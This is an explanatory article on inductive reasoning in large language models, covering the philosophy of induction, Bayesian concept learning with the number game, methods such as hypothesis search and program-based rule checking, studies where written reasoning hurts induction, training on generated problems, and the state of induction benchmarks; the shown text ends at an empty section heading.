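# Inductive reasoning in large language models: how it is tested and whether models can propose new scientific hypotheses

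## What inductive reasoning is and what it asks of a language model

Inductive reasoning, or induction, draws a general rule or a prediction about a new case from particular observations, which support the conclusion but do not prove it. Children do it when they learn what "dog" means from a few dogs, and scientists do it when they infer a law from a set of measurements. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues; ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Researchers want to know whether an LLM can find the rule behind a handful of examples, and whether it can propose a new scientific hypothesis that survives an experiment. In *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Ruan and colleagues observe that earlier work on reasoning in LLMs mostly studied deduction, in the form of mathematical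 proof and program verification.

### Induction, deduction and abduction

Suppose you have found the café on your street shut on each of the last eight Mondays. Concluding that it shuts every Monday is induction, and so is expecting it to be shut next Monday. You could be wrong, since the owner may have been busy elsewhere on those eight Mondays. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the café shuts every Monday and today is Monday, then it is shut today. Now suppose you find it shut on a Thursday, with a plumber's van outside, and infer that a pipe has burst. This is abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis (a proposed rule or explanation that nobody has yet established) that would explain a particular observation. You could be wrong here too, since the plumber may be visiting the flat upstairs.

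Authors agree about deduction but disagree about the border between induction and abduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), an inference is inductive only if it rests solely on observed frequencies. By this definition, someone who has seen many elephants, all grey, and concludes that all elephants are grey because that would best explain the sightings is reasoning abductively. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further in 1965 and treated induction as a special case of abduction. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in LLMs, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) also report the opposite view, that "induction" covers every inference that expands knowledge under uncertainty. Researchers also classify tests differently. Chen and colleagues list ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another,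 as a benchmark of induction, while Salimi and colleagues classify a smaller version of the same puzzles under abduction.

The changing meaning of "abduction" adds to the confusion. Charles Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced the term, mostly used it to mean coming up with an explanation, while philosophers today usually use it to mean choosing the best one. Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, could not find the later sense anywhere in Peirce's writings on the subject. A smaller disagreement concerns predictions. Chen and colleagues classify "give the next term of this sequence" as analogy because it goes from particular cases to another particular case, though they regard analogy as a special form of induction. The older text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* described the definition "from particular to general" as too narrow. The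 wide usage is the practical one for work on LLMs. Under it, inferring a rule or an unseen case from observations counts as induction, and inferring what lies behind a particular event counts as abduction.

### Why observations leave the rule open

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies an inductive conclusion. In one of his examples, bread of a certain look has always nourished you, so you expect the next loaf to do the same. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. The inference needs the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish that premise, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot establish it either, because anyone who argues that nature will stay uniform since it always has been assumes what they are trying to prove.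 Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument has an answer.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further problem that remains even if we grant Hume's premise. He defined an emerald as "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald first examined after t. Assuming that past patterns will continue doesn't help us choose between them, because both describe past patterns.

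Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible hypotheses fit all the observations. Two formulas for the same rule don't count. Chen and colleagues give the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, which fits both (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ), but these agree for every whole number n. Sometimes one more observation can decide between hypotheses, such as an emerald examined after t. But no observation could decide between Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, because they make the same predictions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The usual argument for Einstein's theory is that it does without an ether.

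A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. People plainly have one, since they conclude that emeralds are green rather than "grue" (green if first observed before some future date, and blue otherwise), although every emerald observed so far fits both hypotheses. "Bias" is not a criticism here, because a learner without one could not generalize beyond the cases it had already seen.

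### Bayes' rule and the number game

A simple game makes it possible to calculate with such a bias. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked people to imagine a short computer program that accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few of the accepted numbers, chosen at random, and judges which others the program would accept. If the numbers are 2, 8, 16 and 64, most people think of powers of two. But "even numbers" also fits, as does "powers of two except 32", which is the game's equivalent of grue.

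Bayes' rule gives a way to compare them:

P(h|D) ∝ P(D|h) P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis and D is the data. The prior, P(h), is how plausible the hypothesis was before the data were seen. The likelihood, P(D|h), is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two for every hypothesis and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior, P(h|D), which is how plausible each hypothesis is given the data.

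If the program accepts n numbers, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/n, so the likelihood of four independent draws (with replacement) is 1/n⁴. A hypothesis that excludes one of the observed numbers has a likelihood of zero. The priors in this table are invented for illustration, and the prior for "powers of two except 32" is a hundredth of each of the others.

| Hypothesis | Numbers it accepts | Likelihood of 2, 8, 16, 64 | Relative prior | Posterior |
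|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1/6⁴ = 0.00077 | 1 | 97.9% |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1/5⁴ = 0.0016 | 0.01 | 2.0% |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50⁴ = 0.00000016 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Odd numbers | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four examples are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". If the program accepted all even numbers, four powers of two in a row would be a remarkable coincidence. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, those with smaller sets make the examples more likely, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

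The hypothesis in the second row, "powers of two except 32", has a higher likelihood than "powers of two", by a factor of (6/5)⁴, or about 2, because it explains the small coincidence that 32 never came up. Murphy (2006) points out in *Bayesian concept learning*, a textbook chapter on Tenenbaum's work, that only the prior can exclude this hypothesis. "Exactly the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64" has 5 times the likelihood of "powers of two", so a learner that went by fit alone would memorise its examples.

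The size principle also depends on how the examples were chosen. If somebody picks numbers from 1 to 100 at random and reports which ones the program accepts, a run of powers of two reflects only which numbers happened to be picked, and every hypothesis consistent with the reports gets the same likelihood. Murphy calculates that a learner that ignores set size and weighs "powers of two", "even numbers" and "all numbers below 100" equally gives 88 a two-thirds chance of belonging and 87 a one-third chance. More examples of powers of two will never change those probabilities.

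Priors carry background knowledge, which is useful but also awkward, because a child and a mathematics professor can see the same data, reason without error and reach different answers. Murphy gives the example of the series 1200, 1500, 900, 1400. Most people would expect 400 to belong and 1183 not to if told that an arithmetic rule produced the series. They would expect the reverse if told that the numbers are healthy cholesterol levels.

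Tenenbaum tested the scheme on eight people, who rated 30 further numbers after each set of examples. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers middling ratings, slightly higher for numbers similar to 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, their ratings were close to 0 or 1. The Bayesian calculation matched the ratings closely (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). A version without the size principle did worse (0.74), and one that used only the smallest set that fit the examples did much worse (0.47). The sample was small, but later researchers have built on the result with far larger sets of human data.

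### Five abilities

Anyone who plays this game well, and then plays a version that allows questions, is doing several things, each of which can go wrong independently.

| Ability | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing candidates | Observations, background knowledge | Several hypotheses | The true rule is not among them |
| Checking | One hypothesis, the observations | The cases it gets right and wrong | A mismatch escapes notice |
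| Preferring | The hypotheses that fit | A ranking, or a weight for each | A contrived rule wins, or a true but odd one loses |
| Choosing observations | The hypotheses still in play | A question or an experiment | All the hypotheses predict the same result |
| Revising | Old weights, a new observation | New weights or a new hypothesis | An early favourite outlives the evidence against it |

Bayes' rule compares candidate hypotheses but doesn't generate them. Tenenbaum supplied about 5,000, most of them intervals such as "16 to 23". Without such a list, the possible hypotheses are endless. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) gives "odds but also 16" and "97 and 16" as examples of concepts that fit the single number 16. The danger, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot", is that even a careful comparison will pick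 a false hypothesis if the true one isn't on the list.

Induction uses deduction to check a hypothesis. One derives what the hypothesis implies for each observation and compares that with what was observed. A computer can often do this if the rule is precise enough to run as code. But real observations contain errors, and a single bad measurement should not eliminate a good rule. For the number game, *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) allows a 0.1 probability that any example is a random number, so an example that doesn't fit a hypothesis lowers its score without reducing it to zero.

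Preferring one hypothesis over another takes more than checking whether each fits the examples, and at least one LLM did it differently from people. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. They used 255 sets of examples and asked about every number from 1 to 100. Shown one number, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, while people extended their guesses to neighbours and multiples. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, o1-mini's answers were 0.56 away from those of the standard Bayesian calculation, compared with 0.36 for people. A calculation that uses likelihood alone, with no prior and no averaging over hypotheses, matched o1-mini best (0.42) and people worst (0.66). Likelihood alone favours the smallest set that contains the example, which for 16 is the set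 containing only 16. The model is old by now, so the result is better evidence that an LLM can have one of these abilities without the other than evidence about current systems.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) rates a possible new observation by a standard measure, expected information gain, which is how much one expects the answer to change the weights on the hypotheses. With the hypotheses and priors in the table above, asking whether the program accepts 4 yields no information, since all three surviving hypotheses imply that it does. When the player has seen only 16, asking about 10 is expected to yield 0.49 bits and asking about 32 only 0.08 (one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely). After the player has seen all four numbers, the ranking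 reverses, with 0.14 bits for 32 and 0.003 for 10. The best experiment depends on which hypotheses are still plausible, so a learner that keeps only one cannot work out which experiment is best.

The order of examples should not affect what a learner concludes, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in any order, but it does affect people. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who first saw 30, 31 and 33 settled on "numbers around 30" and kept that hypothesis even as they saw 24, 21, 36 and 39. When 31 came late in the sequence, people settled on multiples of three and disregarded the 31. The effect was stronger when they had to memorise other numbers at the same time. A simulated learner behaved similarly when the researchers cut the number of hypotheses it could hold from 70 to 20, which suggests that people get stuck partly because they have stopped keeping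 track of the alternatives.

### Stating a rule and predicting the next case

A learner can do all of this without naming a rule. In Tenenbaum's calculation, the probability that a new number belongs is the sum of the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include it. With the table's priors, a player who has seen only 16 should give 10 a chance of about 11%, a figure that no single rule yields. After four examples, the chance for 10 falls to about one in 5,000, while the chance for 32 is 98%. Predictions begin to resemble rule-following once one hypothesis has nearly all the probability.

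Researchers designing a test therefore have to choose whether to ask for predictions or a stated rule. Bazigaran and Sohn asked o1-mini only for a yes or no on each number. Piriyakulkij and colleagues required each hypothesis as both an English sentence and a Python program. A stated rule matters more for science because people can inspect it and apply it to cases that nobody thought to ask about. A correct prediction doesn't show whether the model used a rule, or which one.

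### What a language model brings to the task

Developers train an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, billions of internal numbers, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a huge body of text and code. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further, using sample answers or rewards for good outputs. Reasoning models come from post-training that rewards correct final answers, and they write out long workings before they reply. In an ordinary test, the parameters stay fixed. The tester writes a prompt containing the instructions and the observations, and the model continues it token by token. When a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters, researchers call this in-context learning. The choice of tokens is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different hypotheses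 on different runs.

Pretraining gives a language model an inductive bias drawn from what people have written. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* uses this bias by setting a concept's prior to the probability that a small language model assigns to its description. "Powers of two" is a more common phrase than "powers of two except 32", so the contrived rule gets a lower prior. Post-training is less obviously helpful. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided using reasoning models to propose hypotheses, arguing that induction needs many plausible candidates, while reasoning training aims at one answer that earns the reward.

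### What science adds

In science, unlike in the number game, nobody already knows the rule, and a hypothesis must also be novel and testable. It is novel if nobody has proposed or found it before, in published or unpublished work. It is testable if it predicts something that a feasible experiment could show to be false.

The discovery of Neptune illustrates both testability and novelty. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was departing from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed that an eighth planet was responsible. The hypothesis was testable because astronomers could search for the planet and fail to find it. They found it soon after, which confirmed the hypothesis and made it a finding. Novelty is harder to judge. The two men had the idea independently and almost at the same time, so each could sincerely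 have called it new, and a search of the published literature might not have revealed the other's work.

A merely new hypothesis is also easy to produce. Probably very few people have proposed that a program accepts the powers of two except 32, because it is a poor hypothesis. An inductive bias learned from existing text helps to screen out such hypotheses, but it may count equally against a true one that sounds strange because nobody has written it down yet.

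## How language models get from examples to a rule

Chen and colleagues open their survey with a puzzle in which the same rule has been applied to four lists of numbers. The puzzle is small enough to illustrate every method below.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| 5, 9 | 9, 5 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 3 |
| 4, 1, 9, 8, 7, 0, 5, 3 | 3, 1, 9, 8, 7, 0, 5, 4 |

The rule is "swap the first and last numbers". A tester can ask a model to state it or to give the output for a new list. For the list 6, 2, 8, 5, the right output is 5, 2, 8, 6.

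### Answering directly

The simplest method is to put the four examples and the new list into the prompt and ask for the output. The model responds with a list, such as "5, 2, 8, 6", but this doesn't show how it reached that answer.

A model that has found a puzzle's rule and can apply it should get every new list in that puzzle right, so mistakes on some of the lists suggest that it hasn't found the rule or can't apply it reliably. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for this consistency on a collection of list puzzles called List Functions. Answering directly, GPT-4 got 65.1% of the new lists right, but it solved every new list in only 39.6% of the puzzles. On MiniSCAN, where the model translates commands in an invented language, it got 61.7% of individual items right but never a complete set.

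### Reasoning in writing first

A tester can also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. On the puzzle above, a model might write that each output starts with the input's last number, propose "reverse the list", reject that rule because 2, 3 and 4 stay in place in the first example, and then propose swapping the first and last numbers. Later steps can build on earlier ones because each sentence the model writes becomes part of the text it is continuing.

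Language models can also base later steps on an earlier mistake. In the first two examples, the first number goes up by 4 and the last goes down by 4. A model that writes this down as the rule and doesn't check it against the third example will answer 10, 2, 8, 1.

A language model may answer incorrectly even when it has a correct written rule. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 randomly chosen coloured-grid puzzles from ARC. The model solved 17% when it answered directly and 19% when it wrote a hypothesis first. Given a rule written by a person, it still solved only 19%. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in applying the rule.

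### Proposing rules and running them

Both of these 2023 papers therefore used an ordinary computer to apply the rules. In Qiu and colleagues' version, GPT-4 proposes up to five rules in words, then translates each into a short Python program. The computer runs every program on the example inputs and counts the correct outputs. The share of examples that a rule reproduces is its observation coverage. On the list puzzle, the candidates might look like this (ties go to the earlier number).

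| Candidate rule | Examples reproduced | Its output for 6, 2, 8, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | 2 of 4 | 5, 8, 2, 6 |
| Add 4 to the first number, subtract 4 from the last | 2 of 4 | 10, 2, 8, 1 |
| Swap the largest and smallest numbers | 3 of 4 | 6, 8, 2, 5 |
| Swap the first and last numbers | 4 of 4 | 5, 2, 8, 6 |

The process stops if a candidate rule reproduces every example. If GPT-4 had not proposed the last candidate, the next prompt would include the best remaining rule, "swap the largest and smallest", along with the example it failed on, the output it gave and the correct output. GPT-4 would then write revised rules. The researchers allowed three rounds.

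Having GPT-4 propose several candidate rules, which a computer applied to the examples, and then revise them raised the share of list puzzles it solved completely from 39.6% to 61.2%. A single proposal without revision reached 42.4%, so most of the gain came from having several candidates and a chance to fix them. The method also relied on the computer, because GPT-4 was good at proposing rules but bad at following them. When it had to apply its own rules on MiniSCAN, the share of complete solutions fell from over 80% to almost zero. On small coloured grids, however, answering directly got more individual outputs right than the method did (33.1% against 18.7%).

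When revising a rule, GPT-4 seldom dropped a bad idea and tended to add an exception instead. In one case, "remove the value 2" became "remove the value 6 if it is present, and otherwise remove the value 2". In the present example, the equivalent would be "swap the largest and smallest numbers, but in lists longer than five swap the first and last". That rule reproduces all four examples but gives the wrong output for the list 6, 2, 8, 5. Coverage alone cannot distinguish it from the true rule, for the same reason that likelihood alone could not exclude "powers of two except 32". GPT-4's performance also dropped substantially when Qiu and colleagues corrupted one example in eight, and the drop was proportionally larger than people's.

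Wang and colleagues searched more widely by having GPT-4 write 64 hypotheses for each of 100 ARC puzzles, condense them to 8, and write 8 programs for each of those. After up to three rounds of corrections, this solved 30% of the puzzles. GPT-4 solved 23% when it wrote programs without first stating a hypothesis in words. It had proposed a correct rule for only 49 puzzles, and when a person picked out the correct rule each time, the resulting programs solved 33. When GPT-4 was given rules written by people, its programs solved 45, so turning a good description into working code was at least as hard as thinking of the rule. Programs that reproduced all the examples almost always got the new grid right as well, since a grid can have 900 cells and a wrong program will rarely reproduce several grids by accident.

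Words carry background knowledge that helps in thinking of a rule, while writing the rule in code makes it checkable. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) illustrates this trade-off with the sentence "Sam is a dragon". An English reader may conclude that Sam is dangerous, and a Chinese reader that Sam brings good fortune. In code, Sam has exactly the properties the programmer has given dragons.

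Both systems are now dated, but their cycle is still in use. SSR keeps the cycle of running and revising, ARISE refines rules and then trains a model on them, and IDEA applies the cycle to learners that interact with their surroundings. The 2026 system of Piriyakulkij and colleagues belongs to the same family. According to Chen and colleagues, repeated sampling tends to produce one idea in many wordings, and a method called Mixture of Concepts addresses this by having the model list distinct concepts first and then write a hypothesis for each.

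### Predicting from a rule or from similar examples

A model that answers directly may not be using a rule. If the puzzle had also included the example 6, 2, 8, 4 → 4, 2, 8, 6, it could have found the output for 6, 2, 8, 5 by copying that example's output and changing the 4 to a 5, without knowing the rule.

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested separately whether models can state a rule and whether they can predict its output for a new case. The researchers generated rules for transforming lists of digits, such as A, B, C → B+C, B+C, C, and gave models five examples of each. From the same examples, they asked for either the rule or the output for a new list. On lists of three numbers, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 stated the right rule 44% of the time and predicted the right output 79% of the time. On lists of five, the figures were 22% and 65%.

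This gap could have ordinary explanations. A wrong rule can give a right answer, as "reverse the list" does for every list of two or three numbers in the swap puzzle. Stating a rule may also be harder than following it, as it is with the grammar of one's own language. To check that the predictions weren't lucky guesses, Li and colleagues altered one example so that it broke the rule. The accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, then fell from 50% to 13% on rules and from 66% to 15% on predictions. This rules out luck, but it doesn't show that stating a rule is as easy as following it.

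Their better experiment varied how close the examples were to the new list in the question. They measured the distance between two lists as the largest difference at any one position. Near examples differed from the new list by at most 1 at every position, and far examples by more than 1 at every position. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting outputs for lists of five numbers.

| Examples shown | All near | Random | All far |
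|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 52% | 46% |
| 5 | 84% | 66% | 49% |
| 8 | 86% | 76% | 61% |

Three examples near the test list helped GPT-4o more than eight far ones. A solver that had worked out the rule would not need the examples to be near, and near examples also resemble one another, so if anything they give less information about the rule. GPT-4o was plainly relying on resemblance, but it must have done more than copy, because copying could hardly get five numbers right in half the cases when every example is far away. The researchers also tested which other lists the model could answer once it had got one right. At best, its accuracy was above 90% on lists within a distance of 1 and dropped to around 50% over the whole range, so the model seems to have used a rule that holds locally.

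The difference matters most for unfamiliar cases. When Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on lists longer than those in the examples, accuracy fell more for its direct answers than for the outputs of its written rules.

Prediction by resemblance may also explain an odd result in MIRAGE. Asking GPT-4o to reason in writing raised its success at stating list rules from 46% to 50%, but cut its correct predictions from 76% to 57%. The written reasoning may have replaced prediction by resemblance with a method the model was worse at. The models tested had not been trained in long reasoning, and Li and colleagues could not include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because of limits on access.

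### When reasoning makes induction worse

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested models that do have such training. They wrote records of four games (chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack) and asked each model to state the rules behind them. Half the rules were normal, such as a piece that moves any number of squares diagonally. The other half were special rules that the researchers made up. For example, one chess piece moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally, and in the dice game a total that was a prime number beat everything. The chess set had 225 records, with each piece appearing at least three times. Poker had 100 combinations of rules, and the other two games had 36 each.

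Four of the models were ordinary LLMs (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) and four were reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-mini). Most exceeded 90% on the normal rules, which they could have known from pretraining. The reasoning models did worse than the ordinary LLMs on the special rules in all four games. For one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning models from the same companies, scored below 25%.

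The comparison mixes the effects of reasoning and size, because DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ ran in versions with 32 billion parameters and Grok-3-mini is also a small model. Size can't fully explain the results, though, since o3 is a full-sized model and also did badly. The scoring is a bigger concern. GPT-4o judged whether each answer meant the same as the intended rule, and nobody checked the answers against the moves. Many rules can fit three moves of a chess piece, so a model could be marked wrong for a rule that fitted every move it had seen.

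The researchers then read the written steps of three of the reasoning models and sorted the failures into three kinds.

| Error | What it would look like on the list puzzle | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task wrongly | Asking which numbers are even | 3–14% |
| Solving a part wrongly | Concluding "add 4, subtract 4" from two examples | 79–95% |
| Summarising wrongly | Stopping too early, or carrying on past the right answer | 1–8% |

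By far the most common mistake in solving was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits or the positions of chess pieces. This made up 40% to 61% of all failures, depending on the game and model. The other mistakes were generalising from too few examples and inventing rules that nothing in the record supported.

To show how an early error can grow, Jin and colleagues treat the model's current belief as a point at some distance from the truth. If eₖ is the error after step k, then

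eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ) eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here α runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the question the model generates for itself at that step targets its current error. The weight given to the answer is γ, between 0 and 1, and ε is random error in the answer. Suppose the starting error is 1, γ is 0.5 and ε is 0. With well-aimed questions (α = 0.8), each step multiplies the error by 0.6, leaving about 0.08 after five steps. With irrelevant questions (α = 0), the error stays at 1. With misleading questions (α = −0.4), each step multiplies the error by 1.2, so it reaches about 2.5 after five steps.

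After a model writes "add 4, subtract 4", its next question could be whether this rule holds for the third list, which would expose the mistake. A question about what is special about the number 4 would reveal nothing useful, and a question about what exception the third list represents could lead the model further from the swap.

The equation is an illustration, as nobody measured α or ε in a real model. Jin and colleagues also offer a theorem that there is always a best length of reasoning, beyond which the error grows, but their proof fails because it requires the accumulated random error to increase without limit. By their own formula for constant weights, that error levels off, because each well-aimed step shrinks earlier random errors along with the rest of the error. With α = 0.8, γ = 0.5 and random errors of variance 1, the expected squared error falls from 1 towards 0.39 and never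 rises, so longer reasoning does not necessarily do harm in this model, although badly aimed steps do.

The results of their attempted fix support the same conclusion. They gave the reasoning models a template (identify the relevant objects, propose rules, verify them), worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones.

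One experiment qualifies the finding but does not settle it. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained two small models on larger models' written solutions to "what comes next?" number sequences. Accuracy on new sequences rose by up to 46 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.67 for Qwen3-8B, which had less room to improve. Written reasoning can therefore help with induction, but these sequences come from repeated addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the habit that ruined the chess answers is the right one here. The quality of the reasoning also made a large difference. When Qwen3-8B learned from the weaker of two teachers, its scores dropped in 43 of 48 comparisons. The experiment did not rerun the games, and its models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

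Reasoning models have a clear advantage when they are given the rule. *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (2024) found that they were much better than other models at writing programs for sequences such as the primes p for which a square and a cube lie between p and the next prime. This task tests programming and deduction, so the finding does not contradict Jin's result.

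### Training on made-up induction problems

Training needs problems with known answers, but in induction several rules may fit the same examples. The usual solution is to start with a rule and generate examples from it. *Case2Code* (2024) took about 2.3 million functions from a public collection of code, had a language model write inputs for them, and ran the functions to get the outputs. The model being trained sees the inputs and outputs and has to reconstruct the function. *Reasoning Core* (2025) generates number sequences in a similar way. For example, given −1, −1, −2, −6, −24, −120, the solver must find that each term after the first is the previous term multiplied by the new term's position, counting from zero.

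Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Code-driven Number Sequence Calculation*, built a training set called CodeSeq from sequences that they collected online. A language model turned each sequence into a programming problem with a short story, in which the program must return the nth term. The computer checks a solution against terms that it wasn't shown. For the first stage of training, the researchers collected failed programs along with explanations of the failures and corrected versions, so that the model would learn to test its own rule. In the second stage the model earned a reward for each attempt:

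- −1 if the answer was in the wrong format
- 0 if it failed any test
- −λ log(s + ε) + (1 − λ)c if it passed them all

In the last line, s is the share of earlier attempts at the problem that succeeded, and c is the share of the model's own test cases that were correct. The constant λ balances the two, and ε only keeps the logarithm finite. The first term gives a larger reward for solving harder problems. The reward is about three times as large when 10% of earlier attempts succeeded as when 46% did. Without this difficulty term, a model that went through only this stage scored 30.60% instead of 63.36%.

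Both stages together raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 26.89% to 69.55% on new sequence problems, close to o3-mini's 73.20%. On ARC, its score rose from 0.0% to 0.9%, while o3-mini scored 34.5%. One reason for the poor transfer may be how the researchers made the problems. To validate each one, they gave a second model only the story and two inputs, and checked that it produced the right outputs. It can do so only if the story already contains the rule, so much of what CodeSeq teaches may be how to turn a description into a program.

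Training on one kind of reasoning can also help another. Cao and colleagues found that training in deduction carried over to other tasks more widely than training in induction did. The difference was small on realistic tasks, where Qwen3-8B averaged 70.14% after deduction training and 69.49% after induction training.

All these problems have a single correct answer, but evidence often supports only a spread of probabilities, as it does in the number game after a single example. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models on such spreads. An LLM first invents a situation and some questions about it. For example, the situation might be a tournament in which one player wins all but one match, and a question might be how strong that player is. The LLM then writes a probabilistic program,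 which describes how hidden quantities like strength and effort lead, with some randomness, to the results. Applying Bayes' rule to the program and the results gives a probability for every answer from 0 to 100. Training moves the model's probabilities for those answers closer to the program's.

The researchers created 14,912 situations in sports, healthcare and everyday life, with 59,633 questions, and trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B. They kept some patterns of evidence out of training, and on those patterns the models' estimates were much closer to those of probabilistic programs than before training. A model trained only on sports also improved on healthcare. Agreement with people's judgments about sports rose from an R² of 0.509 to 0.775, about the same as the programs' 0.769.

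Training also improved calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a 70% probability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.281 to 0.112. Training on the same questions with only the average answer as the target, instead of the full spread of answers, reduced the gap only to 0.216. The exam score rose slightly, from 60.0% to 61.2%. Rescaling the model's original confidence to suit each exam, which takes much less computation, reduced the gap to 0.100, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.069.

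Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, did worse on the held-out situations than the small Llama model had before any training. This fits the suspicion that training for single correct answers does little to improve judgments under uncertainty. But Gemini did worse only in the sense that its answers were further from those of programs that another LLM wrote, and Zhang and colleagues checked only a selection of those programs. The agreement with people suggests that the sports programs are sensible, but there is no similar check for healthcare. The questions ask only for numbers or multiple-choice answers, so a model can do well without ever stating a rule.

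## Why benchmarks of inductive reasoning are few

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote in *InductionBench* that most reasoning benchmarks test deduction, through mathematics or code, and that induction "remains less explored". Many tests of induction have appeared since, so this is now true of only some kinds of induction.

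### Counting the benchmarks

A survey by Chen and colleagues lists 17 benchmarks of induction. Eight date from 2018 to 2022, none from 2023, and nine from 2024 and 2025. Researchers mostly used the early ones to study other questions, such as how to combine neural networks with symbolic rules. Induction became a research topic of its own only with LLMs. The list is incomplete. The survey's first version, from October 2025, had the same 17 benchmarks, so the version published in July 2026 includes none from 2026.

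*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers both inductive and deductive reasoning, so it allows a comparison between them. It lists 283 benchmarks, 46 of them for reasoning, and puts 23 of the 46 under "logical reasoning", which is mostly deduction. It labels only one as inductive, CLUTRR, in which the model works out how two people in a short story are related, and describes one more, IOLBENCH, as a test of finding linguistic rules. CLUTRR may not test induction, because a model that already knows that a mother's brother is an uncle can deduce the answer. But the ratio of 23 to 2 exaggerates the shortage, since none of Chen's 17 benchmarks is among Ni's 46. The "ARC" in Ni's table is a set of science questions, not the coloured-grid benchmark of the same name.

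Counting the benchmarks labelled "inductive" doesn't work well either. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) uses four "inductive reasoning benchmarks" with 706 problems in total, but these call for proofs by mathematical induction, which is a form of deduction. Peirce used "induction" to mean testing a hypothesis, and He and Chen follow him, so they discuss ARC and List Functions under abduction.

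More tests appeared in 2026. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives a model several small worlds in which some objects are labelled, and asks for one logical formula that picks out the labelled objects in every world. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) hides rules in text games. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), the model proposes test cases to check its guess at a rule. That paper calls induction a key focus in evaluations of reasoning, only a year after Hua and colleagues called it less explored. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) has no new problems, since its 300 were selected for difficulty from an existing set of 375.

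Tests with hidden rules, in which the test's author knows a rule and shows the model only examples of it, are therefore no longer few. Two of Chen's 17 tests have about 250,000 problems or more each. Tests about the real world are still rare. Among the 17, only DEER requires models to state general rules about subjects such as zoology and geology, and it has about 200 test problems. Fair comparisons between kinds of reasoning are also scarce, and Salimi and colleagues asked for more experiments that test the same models on abduction, deduction and induction under comparable conditions.

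### Answers that differ from the answer key

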